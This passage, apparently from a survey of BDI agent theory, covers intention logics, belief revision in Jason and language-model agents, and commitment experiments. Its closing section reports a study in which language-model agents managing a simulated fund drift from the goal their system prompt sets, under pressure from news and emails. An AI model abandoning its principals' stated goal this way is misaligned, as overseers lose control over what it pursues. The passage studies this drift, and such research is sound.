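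An agent can mix strategies, and Rao and Georgeff were particularly interested in one that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such a robot would accept a cancelled delivery, but would not reconsider its route while it still believed the route would work. Later experimenters measured how much such policies hurt performance in changing surroundings.

### What the theorems guarantee

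Rao and Georgeff's first theorem is that a blind agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded. This follows because every intention ends, and a blind agent's intention can end only when the agent believes it has succeeded. The argument resembles the one about Kohl and Everest. If the agent's beliefs are always true, it will also succeed.

The theorem's conclusion can't hold for the robot outside two bricked-up doors. The theorem applies to any agent that satisfies the axioms, and this robot can't satisfy them all. It will either abandon the intention, keep it forever or come to believe something false. Rao and Georgeff themselves wrote that such theorems are less useful than one would like, because the proofs never use the axiom that connects intentions with actions and the result would hold whether or not the agent acted intentionally.

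Their third theorem comes closer to what a designer needs. It concerns a single-minded agent that carries out an intended action at every step. The theorem also requires that if the agent believes its goal will still be achievable after an action, it still believes this once it has acted. Such an agent will eventually believe that it has achieved its goal, and if its beliefs are true, it will have achieved it. Rao and Georgeff think it reasonable to expect this stability of belief "in a world free of surprises". If both doors close while the robot is crossing the corridor, the condition fails and the theorem no longer applies, even though BDI agents were built to cope with such surprises.

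### Side effects, doubtful success and perfect reasoning

The side-effect problem is how to keep a logic of intention from requiring an agent to intend every consequence it foresees. For example, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled may believe that it will hurt without intending the pain. If the filling turned out to be painless, the patient wouldn't look for another way to suffer.

Cohen and Levesque's logic solves the problem only in part. Their goal worlds are a subset of the belief worlds, so if the patient believes that fillings hurt, every goal world that includes a filling also includes pain, and pain becomes a goal. Cohen and Levesque could reply that it is not a *persistent* goal, because the patient would drop it on learning of a good anaesthetic. Rao and Georgeff answered that this works only if the patient at some point stops believing that fillings hurt. A patient who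 always believes it is still committed to the pain.

Rao and Georgeff avoid this by allowing extra goal worlds that match no belief world. In one of them the patient has a painless filling. A goal must hold in every goal world, so pain is not a goal, however firmly the patient expects it. The patient can still decide to bring a painkiller because of that belief. But the patient's goals then depend partly on a world that the patient believes cannot happen, and the axioms permit such a world without giving a reason for the agent to have one.

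An agent still intends whatever follows by logic alone from what it intends. "The parcel is in the room" entails "the parcel is in the room or the building is on fire", so a robot that intends the first also intends the second. This happens in any normal modal logic, the standard kind, in which an attitude such as intention applies to everything that is true in all of a set of worlds. In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, Konolige and Pollack (1993) argued for representing the agent's intentions directly instead, and considered the result much simpler. Su and colleagues replaced the sets of worlds with a looser structure. According to Meyer and colleagues, the logic Su's group developed blocks unwanted side effects, but an agent in it can prefer "p and q" without preferring p.

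A logic of intention should also respect the asymmetry thesis, which says that it is irrational to intend something you believe impossible, but not to intend something you merely doubt you will manage. Branching time allows for this difference. If the robot has to use an unreliable lift, it must believe that some branch leads to the room, but it need not believe that it will end up on that branch. In the simplified version of Cohen and Levesque's definition, however, each world has only one future. Believing that your action brings about p at some time then amounts to believing that it *will*, so the robot could not intend a delivery it had doubts about.

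Branching time also deals with a puzzle called Little Nell. A rescuer intends to save a girl in mortal danger, is confident of succeeding, concludes that she will be safe, and drops the intention as unnecessary. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the rescuer believes only that she is safe on some branches, which is no reason to stop. But the logic's branching trees do not mark any branch as the one that will happen. The logic therefore cannot describe an agent that believes it could carry out its intention but won't, although Bratman's consistency demand applies to such an agent.

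The hardest problem is logical omniscience. An agent in either logic believes every logical truth and everything that follows from its beliefs. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, it also intends every logical truth, such as that a door is open or not open. They accepted this, noting that a weaker semantics would remove part of the problem if they also gave up some standard rules of inference. An air traffic agent that has beliefs about the positions of all the aircraft and the spacing rules, for example, already believes everything that follows from them about the best landing order. Both logics describe agents that need no time to reason, so they leave out the problem of limited reasoning time, which Bratman and his colleagues meant intentions to solve.

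### Intentions as entries in a database

Yoav Shoham proposed a more modest approach in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). A planner decides what to do, while a database stores the agent's beliefs and intentions and keeps them consistent, so the logic has to describe only the database.

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, developed this into a full theory. An intention is a pair (a, t), an action and the time for doing it. They separate strong beliefs, which do not depend on the agent's plans, from weak beliefs, which add what the agent expects if it carries out its intentions. An agent that intends to buy food at noon weakly believes that it will have food afterwards, and can plan a meal on that basis. It need not believe that it has enough money, but it must not believe that it lacks it. This is less than Bratman's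 means-end coherence requires.

The whole database is coherent if the agent weakly believes that it can carry out all its intended actions together. Checking each action separately is not enough, because a household robot, for example, may have enough money for food or for cleaning equipment but not for both. If the robot learns that it cannot afford the food, it has to drop its intention to buy it, then its belief that it will have ingredients, and then its intention to cook.

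The earlier logics mostly left open how an agent should revise its beliefs and intentions. Van Zee and colleagues give rules for this. For example, a new intention can displace old intentions but cannot change the agent's strong beliefs. They proved that a method of revision obeys their rules exactly when it amounts to ranking the possible courses of events, keeping the highest-ranked ones that fit the new information, and selecting a coherent set of intentions to go with them.

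The problem of side effects takes a new form in Shoham's database. Suppose the robot intends to buy food now and equipment two steps later, and the only way to afford both is to rob a bank in between. The database counts as coherent, and it may imply that the robot will rob the bank. The definitions also took several attempts to get right. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues found that an earlier logic for the database by Icard, Pacuit and Shoham had incomplete axioms and too weak a coherence test, and they repaired both.

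### From the logics to running programs

No BDI interpreter computes with possible worlds. Jason's behaviour comes from an operational semantics, a set of rules that define which program state can follow which. The delivery robot's table of cycles shows one run of such rules. We can also use the rules to prove properties of the interpreter. For example, it starts a plan only if the plan's context follows from the belief base at that moment, because the rule for selecting plans requires this.

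However, they don't make the robot single-minded. Without its recovery rule, the robot discards the delivery when it finds the front door closed, even though it believes the back door is open. With the rule, it keeps trying even when it believes both doors are closed for good. A single-minded agent would do neither. One could call the robot open-minded when it lacks the rule, but only because Jason discards the goal along with the intention.

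In the abstract of their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff complained that theories and implementations of rational agents had developed with almost no connection, and they set out to connect them. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues made much the same complaint in *BDI logics for BDI architectures* (2017), writing that "neither fertilized the other" and that logicians still had no agreed account of intention. In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), Yadav and Sardina explain the gap by noting that the traditional logics constrain how a rational agent's attitudes fit together but do not represent its plan library, which largely determines what a BDI program can do.

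As Creel notes, Cohen and Levesque offered their theory as a specification for designers, and a program can meet a specification without computing it. The theory also influenced working systems through its extension to joint intentions, which Jennings used in industrial robotics and Tambe in software for teams of agents. But someone still has to show that a given program meets the specification, which is hardest for commitment. Meyer and colleagues report an almost perfect match between Cohen and Levesque's logic and an agent programming language called GOAL, except that GOAL cannot express the persistence of intentions. They prefer a logic called KARO, in which committing and uncommitting are actions that change the agent's agenda. An agent cannot remove an action from the agenda while it still intends that action for some purpose. This condition refers only to the present, so a program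 could check it more easily than a claim about the whole future.

Some developers of language-model agents have adopted the idea of commitment without the logic. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, cites Cohen and Levesque in designing a chat system that can plan messages in advance. If a user mentions an interview, the system may schedule a good-luck message for the next morning. Ordinary code ensures that the system reconsiders every message before sending it, but the language model judges whether the message still makes sense. If the user has since cancelled the interview, no rule guarantees that the model will take that into account.

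BDI therefore has a formal foundation in two parts, the logics and AgentSpeak(L), and only part of one applies to the other. The logics define belief, goal and intention and support theorems about commitment, but these theorems assume that agents reason perfectly, and often that their beliefs are true or that nothing unexpected happens. AgentSpeak(L) has defined states and exact rules for changing them. Its formal properties hold for real programs, but they concern only the interpreter's steps. Whether an agent keeps its commitments sensibly depends on its plans, so a developer has to verify this for each program, either by proof or by model checking, which automatically searches the program's possible runs.

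## Beliefs in a symbolic store and beliefs in a context window

Jason checks a plan's context against the belief base, so a false belief can make it choose the wrong plan. A BDI agent therefore needs a way to revise its beliefs. A language-model agent does too, but its information about the world is held in several places, and no rule keeps them consistent with each other.

### How Jason updates a belief base

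A Jason agent gets beliefs from its sensors, from other agents' messages and from its own plans, and labels each belief with its source. For example, colour(box1, red)[source(percept)] means the agent has seen that the box is red. The label would be source(agent1) if an agent called agent1 had reported the colour, or source(self) if one of the agent's own plans had added the belief.

Williams's *The Jason Interpreter* describes the sensor update as a comparison of two lists. The programmer supplies code that turns sensor data into a list of statements. Jason adds any statement missing from the belief base, deletes any perceived belief no longer on the list, and creates an event for each change. When the delivery robot's front door closes, open(front) drops off the list, so Jason deletes that belief. This works only if the list covers everything the agent can perceive. If someone moves the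 red box behind a pillar, the agent loses its belief about the box's colour, although the box is still red.

This procedure does not check for contradictions. According to de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, many agent languages avoid them by storing only positive facts. To represent that nothing is on top of a block, an agent stores a separate fact, such as clear(block1). This prevents it from storing a statement together with its negation, but it could still believe that it is in both the lift and the mail room, because nothing defines those as incompatible. Jason also accepts negative beliefs, so it can store a direct contradiction. *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak*, by Alechina, Bordini and colleagues, pointed out in 2006 that Jason left consistency to the programmer. In the usual description of the BDI loop, a revision function keeps new information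 from contradicting old beliefs, but Jason's default function did not do this.

### The AGM theory

The standard theory of how to remove such conflicts is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K that includes everything that follows logically from them. The theory has three operations, where p is a sentence and ¬p its negation:

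```
Expansion:    K + p  =  everything that follows from K together with p
Contraction:  K ÷ p  =  a part of K that no longer implies p
Revision:     K * p  =  (K ÷ ¬p) + p
```

An example adapted from Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, shows how they differ. Suppose an agent believes three sentences:

1. John was born in Portugal.
2. Pedro's birthplace is Massaguassú.
3. John and Pedro were born in the same country.

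It follows that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The agent then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. If it merely expands its beliefs, they become contradictory, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. To revise them, it must first stop believing that Massaguassú is *not* in Brazil, by giving up at least one of the three sentences, and then add the new one.

The principle of minimal change is that the agent should give up no more than it has to. Here it can keep any two of the three sentences, but logic alone does not determine which two, so the agent needs a ranking of its beliefs. If it saw both birthplaces in passports and heard the third sentence as gossip, it should drop the third. If it has no reason to prefer dropping one of the second and third sentences over the other, one AGM method keeps only the first sentence, which both options share.

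Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction works in this way exactly when it satisfies six conditions. The most disputed is recovery, which requires an agent that removes a belief and then adds it back to regain every belief it lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. Under recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, even though only the novel supports those details.

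A program cannot store K directly, because the set of everything that follows from a few beliefs is infinite. It can instead work from a finite list of beliefs, but checking that list for consistency in full classical logic can still take too long. The theory also offers little guidance on where the ranking should come from.

### A revision method for Jason

Alechina and colleagues made belief revision computationally feasible by using a weaker logic with only simple facts and if-then rules. For each belief that a plan adds, their method records the beliefs that led to it.

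The paper's example is an agent that buys shares. Another agent, which the buyer trusts, reports that a company's sales are up. The buyer also believes that the company is well managed, so one of its plans adds the belief that the shares are good to buy. A news service, which counts as perception, then reports a sharp rise in a rival's shares, and a second plan adds the belief that the first company's shares are *not* good to buy. By default, the method ranks perception above messages and, between similar sources, newer information above older. It therefore deletes the belief that the shares are good to buy. It must also delete the lowest-ranked belief that supported this one, or the agent could derive it again.

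The ranking of beliefs follows two rules. A line of support is as strong as its weakest belief, and a belief is as strong as its best line of support. For a store of n beliefs and r plans, with at most k beliefs in any one line of support, the time to remove a belief grows in proportion to kr + n, plus n log n for computing the ranking. The drawbacks are that contraction no longer satisfies recovery and that revision no longer guarantees that the agent accepts new information, since the new belief may be weaker than a belief it conflicts with.

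Suppose the buyer instead learns that the company's manager was a crook and stops believing that the company is well managed. The programmer can choose what happens to the conclusion that depended on that belief. In one setting, the agent drops a belief when nothing supports it any longer. In the other, which is closer to AGM, the agent keeps the belief because nothing contradicts it. Alechina and colleagues consider the first setting more suitable for buying shares.

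The method was planned for later releases of Jason, and *Plan-belief Revision in Jason* (2015) extended it to plans that agents add and remove while running. The programmer still has to decide how much to trust each source and write any plan that drops an intention when the belief it depends on is removed.

### Weights, context and notes

Some of a language-model agent's information about the world is in its context window, and some is in notes that the harness saves outside it. The rest is general knowledge held in the model's weights, the numbers set in training.

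Bădică and colleagues compare this with older knowledge-based systems, which had a "tell" operation for adding a fact permanently. A language model has no real equivalent. In their example, a user tells the model that Costin Bădică, a co-author of the paper, is the new head of Google. The model can use this for the rest of the conversation, but its weights still encode the previous answer, which the next user will get. Further training could change the weights, but it is expensive and affects more than one fact. According to *BeliefShift* (2026), Hase and colleagues found that methods for editing individual facts lacked the consistency and precision that trustworthy revision needs.

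Notes are easier to change, since the harness can overwrite a line. But if a user moves house, the old address may also appear in a summary, a saved preference and an earlier message still in the context window. The model has to work out which address is current each time it reads them. However, the model can draw on knowledge that no programmer has to enter, whereas Jason can connect two beliefs only through rules that someone wrote.

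### How well language models change their minds

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested something close to contraction. A model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the correct answer is B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority and asked again. The correct answer is still B, but now because B has the highest score.

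Ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families all answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% accuracy when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. Many apparently treated the loss of one reason as the loss of the conclusion. When the models wrote out brief reasoning first, the 46.7% rose to 74.5%. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, doing so raised accuracy from 30.9% to 53.5% when the answer should have stayed the same, though the models had answered only 63.1% of the first questions there correctly.

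Instructing the models to review the remaining evidence improved their results by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Further training on a task helped much more, but the benefit carried over only modestly to other tasks. These were small models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The comparison with Jason is still useful because Alechina and colleagues' method would keep B without any training. The method deletes a conclusion only when nothing supports it any longer, and the rule about scores would still support B.

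*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on information that becomes outdated without anyone saying so. For example, a user talks about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. The model then has to answer whether the user still cycles to work, respond to a request for a bicycle maintenance plan that assumes they do, and suggest ideas for this week's commute. The test had 400 such cases, in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The best of the systems first evaluated answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often found the new information but failed to act on it, and often accepted an outdated assumption in the user's question.

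Some cases require considerable guesswork. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model should conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, though the user might be on holiday. Experts checked the cases, but a cautious model could reasonably answer some differently. A Jason agent would miss what the scorpion and the broken leg imply unless a programmer had written rules for them, because neither formally contradicts an earlier belief.

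Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMEM, that looks for outdated memories whenever it saves a new one. This is a belief revision function that uses a language model's judgement instead of logic. A more elaborate store does not always help. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes Nous, a memory system that stores degrees of belief and updates them on new evidence using Bayes' rule. On three conversations from an existing benchmark, Nous did no better than keeping the latest statement, because the conversations contained few unreliable contradictions. On a test full of contradictory and outdated information, it had a large advantage when each observation came with an estimate of its reliability. Jason's source labels give a revision method the same kind of information.

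*BeliefShift* distinguishes revision, in which a model changes its belief in response to evidence, from drift, in which the model's own bias moves the belief. A test that checks only whether the answer changed would count drift as revision.

### Whether a language model believes anything

People naturally describe the meeting agent from earlier as *wanting* to move the meeting and *thinking* that three o'clock is free. Philosophers disagree about what would make this description literally true.

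According to Daniel Dennett, anything has beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of, if its behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail by taking the intentional stance towards it. This means treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett's best argument, from the 1981 essay *True Believers*, involves Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements. Likewise, the meeting agent might check the calendar with a different tool or write to the organiser first. The calculations inside the model would differ, but the same belief and desire would explain the agent's actions either way.

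Others want evidence from inside the model. In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like. It should be generally accurate, cohere with the model's other such states, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. The best argument for this stricter view is that developers train language models to continue text, including text by people who are wrong, joking or playing a part. A model may therefore write "Massaguassú is in Portugal" because the sentence suits the conversation, even if something inside the model represents it as false. Park and colleagues cite studies in which researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, and others in which internal signals of correctness differed from the model's answer.

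Current evidence does not clearly support either side. Chao and colleagues found a gap between retrieving a fact and acting on it, which counts against the models on the criterion of use. A follower of Dennett could answer that people also forget to act on what they know, and that belief is a matter of degree. This view seems to fit the results so far better, since models behave like believers in some settings and not in others. The stricter criteria do not clearly favour BDI programs either. Jason's beliefs meet the criterion of use by design, because the interpreter consults them before starting any plan, but nothing makes them coherent by default.

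Attributing desires or intentions to an agent requires further evidence. A desire should guide action in many different situations, and an intention should also play the roles that Bratman described. To find out whether an agent has either, a developer has to see what it does when something gets in its way.

### NatBDI: a belief base in plain English

A designer can also keep the beliefs in a BDI program and use a language model only to interpret them. *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) describes an agent called NatBDI that works this way. Its belief base is a list of English sentences, and its plan rules have the usual trigger, context and body, also written in English. One rule applies if the task is to get the metal pot, the agent is in the kitchen and it can see that the cupboard is closed. The body of the rule consists of opening the cupboard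 and taking the pot.

To decide whether a rule applies, NatBDI uses an entailment model, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence supports another. If B is the belief base and C is the set of conditions in the rule's context, the test is:

```
B ⊨ C   if   for every c in C there is some b in B such that entails(b, c) = true
```

The belief "this room is called the kitchen" supports the condition "you are in the kitchen", but a logical matcher would need a rule to connect them. The model can also classify a belief as contradicting a condition, or as neither supporting nor contradicting it, and NatBDI treats both results as "no".

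NatBDI needs no method for revising beliefs because it can replace them all after every action. Its test environment, a text simulation of school science tasks called ScienceWorld, gives a full description of the agent's surroundings each time, and this becomes the agent's new set of beliefs. This would not work for an agent that had to remember what was in another room.

Ichida and colleagues wrote the task plans from solutions supplied by ScienceWorld's developers and automatically generated the rules for moving between rooms. When no rule applied, the agent fell back on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. On its own, this policy scored 0.66 out of 1 for finding a non-living thing and putting it in a container. With 30 plan rules, the agent scored 0.98. For melting a substance, 13 rules raised the score from 0.03 to 0.67, and the fallback policy contributed nothing to the 0.67.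 The rules did not cover some cases, such as a broken stove.

These results show that NatBDI can follow good instructions in English, but the comparison is unequal because NatBDI received near-optimal solutions while the other agent had to learn by trial and error. The melting task also had only nine variations. A second experiment kept all the plan rules and changed only the entailment model. The third column gives each model's accuracy on MultiNLI, a standard test of entailment.

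| Entailment model | Parameters | MultiNLI accuracy | Score for finding | Score for melting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 |

RoBERTa's accuracy on the standard test was less than nine percentage points higher than MiniLM's, but its score on the melting task was almost three times as high. A task needs several plans in a row, and one wrong judgement can lead the agent to select an irrelevant plan or leave it with none, so it cannot reach any of the later subgoals.

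NatBDI lacks Jason's guarantee that a plan's context follows from the belief base when the plan starts. We can prove only that the entailment model classified the context as entailed. The model's output is always the same for the same two sentences, but rewording them may change it, and no definition settles in advance which wordings are safe. As an example of a valid entailment, Ichida and colleagues infer that companies "reported cost increases" from the statement that airlines "saw costs grow", although a company can see its costs grow without reporting it. The difference is harmless in conversation but could matter if the plan's next step were to publish the figures.

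Logical matching also fills in variables, so one Jason rule can cover every door in a building, whereas NatBDI's entailment model returns only yes or no. Jason rules can also combine beliefs. If the parcel is in the lift and the lift is on the third floor, a rule can conclude that the parcel is on the third floor. NatBDI compares each condition with one belief at a time, so it would accept that the parcel is on the third floor only if a single sentence in its belief base supported this.

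However, Jason's exact matching doesn't ensure that beliefs are true. If the programmer's code mistranslates a sensor reading and adds open(front) when the door is closed, Jason will match the false belief just as exactly. NatBDI removes much of this translation work and its errors, but it makes uncertain judgements every time it chooses a plan. A developer can estimate how often those judgements are wrong by testing them on sentences like the ones the agent will encounter.

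## Keeping, revising and dropping intentions

An agent that never reconsiders its intentions wastes effort on goals no longer worth pursuing, while one that reconsiders before every step wastes time and may finish very little in a busy world. The delivery robot can make the first mistake because its recovery rule keeps sending it back to doors it believes are permanently closed. It would make the second if it compared every route and pending job each time its wheels turned. The commitment strategies in Rao and Georgeff's logic define when an agent may drop an intention, but a designer cannot use the definitions to work out which strategy will do best in a particular building. That depends on how fast the building changes and how long the robot takes to think, so researchers turned to experiments.

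### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated world for this purpose. A robot moves around a grid with obstacles and earns points by filling holes with tiles, while objects appear and disappear unpredictably. The experimenter can set how quickly the world changes and how the robot divides its time between reasoning and acting. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best division would depend largely on the environment.

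Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version of Tileworld in which the agent only had to reach the holes. They compared *bold* agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsidered after every step. They also varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score as a share of the points available.

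Every agent did worse as the world changed faster. Bold agents did better than cautious ones when planning was slow, because cautious agents kept spending time on new plans that were no better than the old ones. Cautious agents did better when planning was quick and the world changed fast, because bold agents kept walking towards holes that had already vanished. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that kept to their plan unless something relevant happened, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one opening up, and these did better than agents that ignored such events. Like Rao and Georgeff's advice for air traffic control, this works only if the agent can recognise a relevant change with little computation.

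In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the robot had to manage its fuel, could stockpile tiles, and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. She ran 51 trials of each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

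Strongly committed agents tended to score higher. The benefit of commitment grew as the world sped up, reached a peak, and then shrank, though it never became negative. In a slow world, there are few new options and the agent has time to consider them all, so ignoring some of them helps little. As the pace rises, the same amount of deliberation hurts the agent's score more. At even faster rates, the agent completes only a small share of the available tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more. At the slowest and fastest rates, the difference between the most and least committed agents was not statistically significant.

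Pollack presents these results as a replication of Kinny and Georgeff's, but in them the cautious agent never overtakes the committed one. One possible reason is that Pollack's main experiment varied only commitment and the rate of change, not planning time. It therefore doesn't test the case that matters most for language-model agents, in which planning takes very little time.

### Putting a price on deliberation

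In both experiments, the designer fixed the agent's boldness in advance. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to adjust its boldness while running, since a designer may not know how the environment will behave. Their BDI loop includes a function called `reconsider`, which runs after the agent updates its beliefs. If the function returns "true", the agent deliberates and, if necessary, makes a new plan. Otherwise, the agent carries out the next step of its current plan. Ideally, the function would return "true" only when deliberating would change the agent's intentions.

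To approximate this, Schut and Wooldridge borrowed a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who had treated deliberation as one more action with a value of its own. The agent compares the next planned action with the action it would expect to choose after thinking again:

```
Deliberate if   E[value of the action chosen after deliberating]
              − E[value of the next planned action]
              > cost of the time spent deliberating
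```

Suppose that the delivery robot loses two points each time it deliberates, which takes two seconds. During a busy morning, there is a 10% chance that an option worth 30 points more has turned up since it last checked. The expected gain is three points, so the robot should deliberate. In the evening, the chance falls to 5% and the expected gain to 1.5 points, so it should keep going. By comparing the expected gain with the loss, the same program can switch from cautious to bold behavior over the day.

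Schut and Wooldridge reported that agents using this rule outperformed agents with fixed policies in the Tileworld. However, they assumed that the agent knew how likely each change was and that these probabilities stayed constant, which they acknowledged was a strong assumption. The rule also looks only one deliberation ahead, because considering every possible sequence of deliberations would take longer than the deliberation the rule was meant to control.

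These comparisons show which policy performs best among those tested, but not how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. For a small Tileworld, researchers can calculate an optimal policy exactly, and it outperforms a BDI agent. The calculation soon becomes impractical as the world grows, but the BDI agent can still run.

The standard AgentSpeak(L) cycle has no `reconsider` function. To make the robot reconsider an intention, a Jason programmer has to write plan rules that react to particular events, such as a cancelled delivery, and drop the intention. The programmer therefore decides in advance which events trigger reconsideration.

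### Whether language-model agents follow their plans

A language-model agent that follows the ReAct pattern calls the model before every action. This design makes it a cautious agent, since any call may produce an action that departs from the plan. The plan is only text in the context window, which the model may follow, improve on or ignore.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow a plan they have written. The agents were tested on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs). Each of three models wrote a plan, then worked through the task in a ReAct loop with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in order, allowing extra actions between steps.

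| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents followed long plans less often than short ones. On ALFWorld, Gemma followed 49.6% of its plans with four or five steps, 4.8% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. Some decline is expected, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. But if Gemma had the same chance of missing each step, its rate would have fallen only to about 36% for plans with six or seven steps. DeepSeek's rate fell from 36.7% to 21.4%, close to the roughly 23% that the same calculation predicts.

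These percentages are rough. On a sample of ALFWorld runs, the checking program agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed with each other no better (kappa was between 0.31 and 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Departing from a plan can also be the right choice, as when an agent finds a drawer empty and skips the step of taking a cup from it. The check cannot distinguish an agent that has reconsidered for a good reason from one that has lost track of its plan.

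Oota and colleagues then had ordinary code control the order of execution, using four kinds of planning. This table shows the share of tasks that DeepSeek solved.

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 0.440 | 0.384 |
| ReAct with the plan in the prompt | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Code runs a fixed plan without changing it | 0.556 | 0.372 |
| Code runs one step at a time, and the model can revise the rest | 0.633 | 0.395 |
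| Code hands subgoals to separate workers | 0.840 | 0.442 |
| Code runs several candidate plans, and a judge picks the best attempt | 0.918 | 0.400 |

Compared with putting the plan in the prompt, the best method for each benchmark raised success from 0.48 to 0.92 on the household tasks in ALFWorld and from 0.36 to 0.44 on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The table gives only weak evidence that agents do much better when code makes them keep to their plans, partly because the method that reached 0.92 attempts each task several times. The cleanest test is a fixed plan that the agent cannot change, which raised DeepSeek's success by 0.076 on ALFWorld and by only 0.012 on SWE-bench Verified, where it did slightly worse than having no plan. A fixed plan helped Gemma much more on ALFWorld, raising success from 0.153 to 0.515, so holding an agent to its plan may matter more when the model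 is bad at keeping track of one.

An agent could succeed without finishing its plan. With separate workers for the subgoals, DeepSeek solved 84% of the ALFWorld tasks but completed its full plan in only 37%. A judging model's scores for the plans also had little relation to whether the agent succeeded.

### Committing to what the agent has not seen

An agent also has to decide how far ahead to commit when it can see only part of its surroundings. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies. An *aggressive* agent guesses whatever it doesn't know, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action. A *conservative* agent relies only on what it has observed, so it plans as far as the next unexplored room, looks around and plans again.

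In one of the two test environments, the agent had to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. Some aggressive agents received statistics about the layout, such as that one room was directly east of another 86% of the time. The other environment involved moving household objects between rooms, and the model could use common sense to guess where things were.

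Both policies solved a similar share of the tasks. In the coin task, aggressive agents had many more plans rejected. They needed about as many calls to the model as conservative agents did, unless they were given the statistics, in which case they needed around 40% fewer. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so part of this reduction may come from better information rather than longer commitment.

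Whether fewer calls are worth more failures depends on the application. A rejected move does no harm in a simulated building, but a delivery robot that assumes a door is open may drive into it. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive commitment in familiar, low-stakes settings and conservative commitment in unfamiliar or high-stakes ones. They also tested mixtures of the two with adjustable settings.

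When aggressive agents wrote their assumptions out in a formal planning language, they treated the statistics almost as facts. For example, they wrote an 86% chance that two rooms connect into the plan as a connection. This did little harm because the statistics in this experiment were accurate, but it would do more if the statistics were out of date. The delivery robot avoids this problem because its partial plan doesn't specify which door to use, whereas an aggressive agent would choose one.

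### Goals that drift

A plan can fail without harming anyone's interests, because the agent can make another for the same goal, but losing the goal is more serious. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this problem, called goal drift, by having four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly instructed it to change. A drift score of 0 meant that the agent pursued its goal as well as it had without this pressure, and 1 was the maximum drift.

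When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. But this wording was not enough in a second experiment, which told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its real goal, and then to switch to cutting emissions. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more when the first phase was longer. The fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal even after 64 rounds of trading and more than 90,000 tokens.

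Agents drifted more often by failing to act than by taking wrong actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, almost always bought the right stocks after the switch but often failed to sell the polluting ones it already held. In BDI terms, the agent had adopted the new goal without undoing what it had done for the old one.

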